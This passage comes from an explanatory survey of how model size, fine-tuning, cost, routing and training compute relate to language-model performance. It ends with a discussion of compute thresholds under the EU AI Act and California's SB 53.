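Training a model to reason usually helped. The one clear exception was the Ministral models, whose reasoning versions did worse than the instruction-tuned versions on almost all datasets. Warner and colleagues could not determine why.

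Fine-tuning on the task gives small models their largest advantage, especially when the answers must follow fixed conventions. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters were fine-tuned to identify relations between people, places and other entities in text. The best of them beat two leading commercial systems on all seven general datasets. The commercial systems were not fine-tuned and had no examples in their prompts, so part of the gap may come from the lack of guidance on how each dataset uses its labels.

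Such conventions explain much of the result in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), where models had to sort documents into 51 subcategories and return the answer in a fixed format. The fine-tuned model beat leading commercial models by 15 to 20 points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real data. It beat an untuned Qwen3.5 27B with a careful prompt by 8.7 points on the broad category and by 29.2 points on keeping to the list of subcategories. A larger model with a stricter output format might close some of that gap, so it is worth testing one before training anything.

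Training a model further on the subject but not the task is less dependable. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with extra medical training did about as well as a general 24-billion-parameter model on three of four medical benchmarks. Applying the same recipe to a 24-billion-parameter model made it perform worse.

Fine-tuning makes the most sense when the labels are stable, there are enough correct examples to learn from, and the volume of work is large enough to justify the effort. If the categories change every month, a larger model that follows written instructions is easier to maintain.

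### Where size wins clearly

Within a single model family, some of the largest gains from size are on difficult reasoning. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. The Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters solved 21.5 percent, and the one with 397 billion parameters (17 billion active) solved 67.5 percent. Du and colleagues had removed problems that nearly every model or almost none could solve. This widens the gap, because one model's lead over another in percentage points is largest on problems of medium difficulty. Even so, a different prompt or scoring rule is unlikely to close a gap of 46 points.

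Larger models also did better on open-ended medical questions, where a second model judged the answers. The Qwen3 Thinking models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters had win rates of 0.363, 0.413 and 0.516.

Extra training doesn't always make up for a lack of parameters. Google's MedGemma models are versions of Gemma 3 with further medical training. Warner and colleagues found that this training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 0.321 to 0.378, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached 0.461 without it.

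Some fine-tuned models also seem to have a minimum useful size. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models on finding and labeling medical terms in Japanese clinical text. After fine-tuning, dense models with 27 billion parameters came close to those with 70 billion, so there was little reason to use the larger size. But the fine-tuned model with 1.8 billion did worse than two much older BERT models.

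Larger models are also often less sensitive to changes in the answer options. Warner and colleagues found that reordering the options usually affected smaller models more, and that smaller models lost more accuracy when a question gained a fifth option.

The same holds for quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. When Harris and colleagues reduced Llama 3.1 from 16 bits per parameter to 4, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on average and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.2. On classifying causal claims, they lost 8.8 and 1.7 points, respectively. This kind of quantization cuts parameter memory by about 70 percent, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits in less memory than a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. An organization that runs models on its own hardware should consider testing both.

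### Measuring the cost of an answer

Providers charge by the token, so the cost of an answer depends on its length as well as the price:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Reasoning tokens are billed as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that they made up a median of 94.7 percent of the cost when models reasoned before answering. That expense is hard to justify for looking up a fact or reformatting text.

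Small models can lose their price advantage by reasoning at length. On *OckBench*, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an average of 116,200 tokens per problem, and the 397-billion-parameter one wrote 26,200. The small model is therefore cheaper per problem only if its tokens cost less than about 23 percent as much as the large model's. It also solves far fewer problems, so it is cheaper per correct answer only if its tokens cost less than about 7 percent as much. The difference in length is probably smaller on ordinary work, because Du and colleagues chose the problems on which token use varied most between models.

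Long answers don't always make a model expensive. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 82.5 percent of the same problems, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 82.0 percent. Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens, but its output for the whole test cost $4.70, against $9.50 for GPT-5.4. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro solved slightly fewer problems than GPT-5.4 and cost $12.60. Parameter counts and list prices would not have predicted this order.

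Even among cheap models, the one with the lower list price can cost more to use. *Switchcraft* (2026) measured the cost of requests in which models call other software. Qwen3.5 9B had a lower list price than GPT-5 nano, but each request cost 29 percent more because it used more tokens.

The cost of a task varies widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on data-analysis tasks and found that a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model, a ratio of about 150 to 1.

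On long engineering tasks, the best choice depends on the budget. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports these results at full length:

| Model | Average score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | $234.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | $38.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1% | $87.70 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than any of these, at $105.08 per attempt. Among cheaper runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest below that. At about $1.40 per attempt, a GPT-6.1 Sol run that was stopped after a small fraction of the allowed time scored 14.7, while a full DeepSeek run scored 12.4. So a strong model with a tight time limit can score higher than a cheaper model that runs to the end, at the same total cost.

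Models that otherwise look equal can differ widely in waiting time. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen3 Thinking model and GLM-4.6 had similar accuracy and cost on a test of customer-service tasks, but the Qwen3 model took an estimated 262 seconds and GLM-4.6 an estimated 32.

### Putting a price on errors

A table of accuracies and costs doesn't say whether a cheap model with more errors is better than an expensive one with fewer. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, combine everything into one figure, the expected total cost per item:

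total = C + λ_L × L + λ_E × e

Here C is the cost of running the model, L is the waiting time and e is the share of answers that are wrong. The prices λ_L and λ_E are what the user would pay to avoid a second of waiting and a single error. If waiting time doesn't matter, the larger model is the better choice when

λ_E > (C_large − C_small) / (e_small − e_large).

Suppose a small model answers 90 percent of easy items and 40 percent of hard ones correctly, while a large model answers 95 and 75 percent. If 80 percent of the items are easy, the small model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent overall and the large one scores 91. The large model therefore makes 11 fewer errors per 100 items. If the small model costs 0.1 cents per item and the large one costs 1 cent, the large model is worth the extra 0.9 cents per item when an error costs more than 0.9 / 0.11, or about 8 cents.

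Most errors in office work cost more than 8 cents. If someone earning $30 an hour spends five minutes correcting a mistake, that costs $2.50 in wages. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis at $333, based on malpractice payouts. They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available.

That advice fits high-stakes work better than bulk processing. If a model tags ten million product descriptions, each error may cost almost nothing, and a later check may catch the ones that matter. The evidence for the advice also comes from mathematics questions and six models that are now old. The paper gives two different thresholds, $0.01 and $0.20 per error, for when reasoning models are worth using.

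You can use the same formula to choose a model's reasoning effort. On *OckBench*, raising GPT-5.5 from medium to its highest effort increased its accuracy from 86 to 90 percent and the total output cost from $28.20 to $79.60. The higher setting produced eight more correct answers for an extra $51.40, or about $6.40 each, so it is worth using only if an error costs more than that.

### Sending easy and hard items to different models

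A router is a program that reads each item and selects a model to answer it. In the example above, a perfect router would send every easy item to the small model and every hard one to the large model. It would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87 percent at a cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units.

Real routers make mistakes. If this one sends 10 percent of the easy items to the large model and 30 percent of the hard items to the small one, then

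accuracy on easy items = 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 95 = 90.5 percent

accuracy on hard items = 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 40 = 64.5 percent

overall accuracy = 0.8 × 90.5 + 0.2 × 64.5 = 85.3 percent.

The large model now answers 22 percent of the items, so the cost is 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 10 = 2.98 units.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| Large model for a random 22% of items | 82.4% | 3.0 |
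| Router with mistakes | 85.3% | 3.0 |
| Perfect router | 87.0% | 2.8 |
| Large model only | 91.0% | 10.0 |

The random row is the right comparison for a router, because any method that uses the large model more often will raise accuracy. This router is about 3 points more accurate than a random choice at the same cost. By the total cost formula, the router has a lower total cost than either model alone when an error costs between about 37 and 123 units. The small model is the better choice below that range, and the large model is better above it.

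Even the perfect router in this example scores 4 points lower than the large model, because the large model is also better on easy items. Studies of routing use a more demanding ideal, the oracle, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever at least one does. If the two models' errors were independent within each group, the oracle would score 96.6 percent, because the small model would sometimes be right when the large one was wrong.

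Current routers fall far short of the oracle. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and one of them simply looked up similar past questions and checked which models had answered them correctly.

Most of the shortfall came from questions that few models could answer. On one benchmark, these were 13 percent of the questions but accounted for 64 percent of the shortfall. Lu and colleagues found that routers mainly learn which models are good overall, which doesn't help when the right answer comes from an unexpected model. More training data and larger routers raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

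The best single model is a more useful standard than the oracle for deciding whether to install a router. Li and colleagues compared several routers with GPT-5, the most accurate of 13 leading models in their test. The best router raised accuracy by up to 4 percent, or cut costs by up to 31.7 percent without losing accuracy. Several others failed to match GPT-5's accuracy however much they spent. OpenRouter, a commercial router that chose from its own larger set of models, was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5.

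In a separate test with 20 small models, the best routers did about as well as a rule that picks one model for each dataset. This suggests starting with a rule, such as one model for coding and another for summaries, and adding a trained router only if it beats that rule on the real task.

Routing among the strongest models adds little accuracy. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared leading models on 14 benchmarks in mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6 percent of the best score on each, so choosing the best model for every benchmark would have added only 2.4 points on that scale. The main reason to route among such models is to save money.

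Unlike a router, a cascade gives every item to the small model first and passes it to the large model if the small model's answer seems uncertain. If the same 22 percent of items reached the large model, the total would be 1 + 0.22 × 10 = 3.2 units, slightly more than with the router, and those items would take longer. But a cascade can use the small model's attempt as well as the question to decide which items to pass on.

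Zellinger and Thomson found that using the large model alone usually beat a cascade when errors cost more than $0.10 each and waiting time didn't matter. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was unusually good at detecting its own errors. This ability can make a first model more useful than a slight advantage in accuracy would.

Some systems can also pass a question to a person instead of answering it. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the small model make that decision instead of always consulting the large one first. On average, costs fell by 13 percent and errors by 5 percent, while the share of unanswered questions rose by 4.1 percent. This works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions.

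### Common mistakes in choosing

Testing one large model is not enough to judge them all. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared models at detecting signs of anxiety in social media posts. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Whether the small model looked better or worse than a large one therefore depended on which commercial model it was compared with.

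Compression can also make size comparisons misleading. The largest model that Harris and colleagues tested, Mistral Large with 123 billion parameters, ranked behind all the Llama 3 models with 70 billion. But it was the only model in the main comparison run at 4 bits, because they lacked the hardware to run it at 16. The Llama models lost little performance at 4 bits, but Mistral Large may have lost more, so its rank is weak evidence about the effect of size.

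A convenient metric can also lead to the wrong choice of model. *Are Small Language Models Ready to Compete with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Jain and Chadha, 2024) reported that the base version of Gemma 2B was the best of the small base models on 6 of 12 task types, often ahead of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper scored each output by how similar its meaning was to that of a reference answer. This is reasonable for a title or a summary, but in a classification task a wrong label can score well because its meaning is close to that of the right one. Among the instruction-tuned versions, Mistral 7B came first on every task type.

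Sinha, Virk and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ArxEval* that Qwen2.5 7B recalled scientific papers better than the 14-billion-parameter version. On the first of two tests, both models averaged 0.559. On the second, the researchers asked each model for 530 paper titles with their DOIs, the standard identifiers for publications. The smaller model gave 172 DOIs, of which 70 existed, and the larger one gave four, none of which existed. But every real DOI from the smaller model belonged to a different paper from the one it named, so neither model was suitable for anyone who needed correct references.

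## Predicting capability from size and training compute

Forecasters and regulators often have to judge a model before it is trained, when its planned size and training compute may be the only figures they have. These figures predict loss well and average scores fairly well, but they predict scores on individual tasks much less reliably.

### From compute to loss to score

The usual forecast has two steps. The first uses a scaling law fitted to small models to predict a larger model's loss from its training compute. The second uses a fitted curve to convert that loss into a task score.

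Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text. With M for the number of training tokens per parameter, their two formulas are

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

error rate = ε − k × exp(−γL)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited training, and the other constants come from fitting. In the second formula, the error rate stays near ε while the loss is high and drops faster as the loss falls.

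In the first step, Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent, using runs that took 300 times less compute. They then chained the two steps to predict error rates for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table shows how far each prediction was from the actual error rate, as a percentage of that rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
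|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14 | 28.96 | 15.01 | 16.80 | 79.58 |
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.21 | 14.39 | 8.44 | 25.73 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.06 | 16.55 | 1.92 | 81.96 |

Results were predictable on average across tasks, but often not on individual tasks. If a model gets 30 percent of HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 80 percent would put the figure at 54 or 6 percent.

Forecasts of average scores are more accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by 8 points, independently of one another, their average typically misses by only about 2. Still, an error of 0.05 percent is partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error rose to 10.64 percent. They also included only tasks on which small models had already made some progress, meaning that at least one model with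 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance.

### How many tasks scale smoothly

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the full set of 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had drawn their 17. Scores on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

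Some of the other 61 percent are therefore tasks on which better models do improve, but in a sudden jump that a forecaster could not have predicted from the smaller models. The problem also affects tasks that are not too hard for small models. CommonsenseQA passed the filter of Gadre and colleagues, yet its scores went up and down in their data.

The same task can also scale differently from one laboratory to another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three showed different trends between the studies. CommonsenseQA showed a clear trend in the second study, which used more answer options per question. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

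The text used to measure the loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve faster at CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.

The strongest reply to these findings is that few forecasts need to be about a single task. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger run may care mainly about the average of many tests, and Gadre and colleagues predicted that average to within 3 percent on all three training collections. The average is less useful to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill or a buyer with one job to do.

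Some irregularity may also come from poor training of the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined how sensitive models are to hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. The scaling law for the loss was not visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

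Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the hyperparameter combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations at each size therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. Giving every size the same small number of trials makes extra parameters look more useful than they are.

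The follow-up deals with loss, so it doesn't overturn the 39 percent figure, which Lourie and colleagues repeat. They also rely on earlier work in which models with the same training data and the same loss had the same capabilities. Even if that holds, a forecaster still has to know which scores correspond to a loss that no model has reached.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that averaging the loss throws away useful information. It describes a neural network that predicts task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens as training proceeds. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, 44 percent lower than that of the usual formulas. But it needs detailed records from a training run, so it can't help someone who knows only a planned budget.

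### Skipping the middle step

Errors in the first step can grow in the second. Suppose a task's accuracy rises steeply as loss falls, from 50 percent at a loss of 2.00 to 55 percent at 1.98. A 1 percent error in the predicted loss then causes a 5-point error in the predicted accuracy.

Researchers at Apple avoided this by predicting accuracy directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

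−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy after a correction that sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1. A and α differ from task to task. As an example, take a test with four options on which a model scores 62.5 percent at 10²¹ operations and 70 percent at 10²². The corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.6, which give α = 0.13. The formula then predicts 76.5 percent at 10²³ and 81.8 percent at 10²⁴, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a little less than the one before.

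For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit, the direct formula missed by 2.0 percent on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 6.4 and 6.7 percent. In a separate breakdown of all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was higher, at 4.7 percent, and its largest error was 13.4 percent, on a set of programming problems.

These forecasts hold under narrow conditions. Every model had the same design and mix of training text, and the main formula assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they did not test mixture-of-experts or instruction-tuned models. When they trained a second series on C4 alone with similar compute budgets, its scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A formula based only on compute would have given both series similar forecasts.

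They also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens. Like the loss formula it is based on, this version always predicts a higher score for the larger of two models trained on the same amount of text, so it can never predict a reversal.

### How much of the variation size explains

Studies of existing models often report R², the share of the variation in scores that a fitted line accounts for. It is 1 if every model falls on the line and 0 if the line predicts scores no better than their average would.

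*EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on more than 8,000 scanned questions from civil service exams in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. For 14 open models, accuracy rose with model size as about 16.8 × log(size), with R² = 0.41. The formula does not give the base of the logarithm, but it must be 10, because refitting the published scores gives about 17.6 points per tenfold increase in size.

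Within a single series, scores seem to rise less steeply with size than this line suggests, but much more consistently. The three Qwen2-VL models, with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored 25.5, 31.4 and 44.7 percent, a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in size. The three Ovis2 models gained at almost the same rate, and in both series each larger model scored higher. Most of the scatter comes from differences between families. For example, four models with 7 billion parameters scored between 7.2 and 32.3 percent.

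Some of that scatter does not reflect differences in capability. Six of the 14 models scored below the 23.7 percent expected from guessing, and the scoring program counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini also scored higher than GPT-4.1 (56.3 percent versus 54.7), but their sizes are not public and the gap is only about two standard errors.

The figure is far higher for recall of obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, whose method produced the loose estimate of GPT-5.5's size, Li (2026) found R² = 0.91 between accuracy and the logarithm of size for 93 open-weight models. A close link is to be expected because a model has to store a fact such as the founding year of a particular museum, which takes parameters, whereas it can work out a sum it has never seen. Among mixture-of-experts models, total size explained more of the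 variation (R² = 0.67) than active size (0.41), which fits this explanation.

However, Li's test design favors a strong link. He dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which removes many possible cases of a weaker model beating a stronger one. His models also span 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and a wider range raises R² even if each model's distance from the line stays the same. If they had covered only the range in *EuraGovExam*, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, the same scatter would give an R² of about 0.60. The remaining difference between 0.60 and 0.41 may come from the kind of test or from the filtering.

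A high R² also leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one model, as the wide interval around Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 shows.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, also found that size mattered most for knowledge. They rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or natural science a question requires, and worked out the level each of 15 models could handle on each scale. Size largely determined the knowledge levels, while training to reason step by step raised the levels for reasoning and, surprisingly, for understanding other people's minds.

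These profiles can predict success on individual questions, including questions from new benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K and 13.3 percent on the hard part of OlymMATH, another mathematics test. The model's size cannot explain this gap. The ratings show that the OlymMATH questions require much more reasoning, without using any model's errors to define difficulty.

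### Predicting scores from other scores

Results on ordinary benchmarks predict a model's other abilities better than its training compute does. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on common tests. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that reproduce most of the differences in a large table. One combined score, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 percent.

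Within a family f, a model's general ability S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its compute:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The two constants describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. R² was above 0.9, but many families have only a few models, which makes a high R² easier to get. Any three rising scores at evenly spaced values of log C give an R² of at least 0.75.

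Ruan and colleagues then used the combined scores to predict performance on harder tasks. They fitted their curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B and tested them on 30 models with more. On tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words, the combined scores predicted the stronger models' performance far better than compute did. They published their formulas in May 2024 and four months later found that these predicted the results of 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1 405B. The method also predicted GPT-4's results as an agent from those of weaker models, although GPT-4's compute is unknown.

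This method requires a model that has already been tested. It can estimate how well a finished model will do on an expensive new benchmark, but a forecast for a planned model still depends on θ and ν, which are unknown for a new family until a few of its models are out.

Reversals can occur in the part of the variation outside general ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on a much larger set of models. Three combined scores explained about 95 percent of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute. More compute therefore gives little reason to expect a better score on a task that depends heavily on the other two.

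### The best score a given budget can reach

A regulator may care more about the best result a model could reach with further training than about its average result. Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit from about 5,000 existing results and 2,400 new ones. For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped curve so that 98 percent of models with a given pretraining compute score below it. The limits at 10²⁴ operations are as follows:

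| Benchmark | What it tests | Limit at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | varied difficult tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MUSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% |

They checked the curves by fitting them to models from one period and applying them to models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98 percent. Even a 2-point shortfall means that 4 percent of new models scored above the curve, twice the intended share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points for the curves and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Including compute improved the predictions, but part of their apparent accuracy comes from how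 little the best scores change from one period to the next.

Mathematics was the clear exception, because its limit kept rising. In a separate analysis by parameter count, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the mathematics limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 percent at the earliest date in their data to 94 percent at the latest. The limit on MMLU-Pro rose from 15 to 52 percent. They conclude that knowledge still depends on model size, while small models have nearly caught up in mathematics.

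The second half of that conclusion depends on measuring gains in percentage points. In their latest fit, the odds of a correct answer rise more steeply with size in mathematics (slope 0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). If the fit uses natural logarithms, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters would raise the limit from 94 to 98 percent in mathematics and from 52 to about 70 percent on MMLU-Pro. Larger models might therefore still have an advantage on a harder mathematics test.

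Zhang and colleagues also found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, mainly when the models came from different families. The limits for tuned models rose much more steadily with compute. Some of that steadiness is expected, because a limit drawn from many models varies less than a single model's score, but it suggests that compute predicts what a model could be made to do better than it predicts what the model does on release.

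### Falling parameter needs

If smaller models keep improving, any forecast based on size goes out of date. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) puts a rate on this. It defines a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months on five benchmarks.

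At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about 12-fold in a year, so a score that took 70 billion parameters would take 5.6 billion a year later. It would take less than half a billion after two years, but the rate is not reliable enough to project that far. It depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, as the paper notes, and developers may train on material that resembles popular benchmarks. According to Tsinghua University, the team behind the law also builds high-density models for small devices, so it has an interest in the result.

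Li illustrates the trend by saying that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. A tenfold drop over three years would mean the required parameter count halves about every 11 months, much slower than the law predicts, though an even smaller model might also have matched the 2023 one.

Recall of obscure facts has hardly followed the trend. If density for these facts had grown as the law predicts, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month across 100 models with known release dates, which is not significantly different from zero. This shows only that the law does not extend to this kind of knowledge, although Li calls it a falsification of the law. Newer small models may still have improved at reasoning or following instructions.

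### Compute thresholds in law

Two laws impose extra duties on some developers based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them a year later.

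California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish basic safety information about new models and report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Both thresholds apply to training compute, so a model's size alone doesn't determine whether it crosses them. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 290 billion parameters and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ at about 910 billion. A smaller model can cross them if it is trained on more tokens. Llama 3 70B used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens and would have crossed the European threshold with 24 trillion. Only active parameters count toward training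 compute, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters but only 104 billion active ones, would cross the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 160 trillion.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate compute before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure against records of chip use. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold would exempt small companies and most academics. Heim and Koessler want compute to be used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding what a developer must do.

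Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, criticized the approach the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, further tuning, access to tools and more compute at the time of use can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss dangerous models below it and burden harmless ones above it. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

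### What reversals imply for thresholds

Many cases in which a smaller model beats a larger one are consistent with a compute threshold, because the smaller model was trained with at least as much compute. Chinchilla, for example, used slightly more compute than Gopher. The dense Qwen3-VL model that beat a much larger mixture-of-experts model had more active parameters, so it would also have used more compute if both had trained on the same number of tokens.

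Other reversals remain when models are ranked by training compute instead of size. Llama-2-7B clearly beat Llama-2-13B on IBM Evidence with little more than half the compute. The Inverse Scaling Prize ranked its models by compute from the start. Across families, Llama 2 13B beat the larger MPT on MMLU with slightly less compute (about 1.6 × 10²³ operations versus 1.8 × 10²³).

These cases only slightly weaken the case for a first filter. Most involve models trained with similar amounts of compute or tasks designed to make large models fail. Within families of vision-language models, the smallest model rarely outperformed the largest. If two models come from the same period and had similar training, but one used a hundred times as much compute, it is reasonable to examine that one first. The steady limits that Zhang and colleagues found for tuned models also support this approach.

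Hooker's criticism is strongest on changes over time. The limit for 13-billion-parameter models in mathematics rose by about 90 points during the period Zhang and colleagues studied, so a fixed amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of skill. If the compute needed for a skill fell half as fast as the densing law implies for parameters, a skill that first appeared at 10²⁶ operations would be achievable with 10²⁵ less than two years later. The compute needed to recall rare facts would probably fall much more slowly.

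Benchmark scores provide less evidence about the other half of her argument, that compute is a poor guide to risk. None of these studies measures harm, and a model can be dangerous because of a single skill, while forecasts of single skills are the least reliable. Higher average ability may also come with new failures, as in the Inverse Scaling Prize, which is a reason to test large models even if their scores are excellent.

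The European Commission can use other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users, to designate a capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. California's definition has no such exceptions, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.
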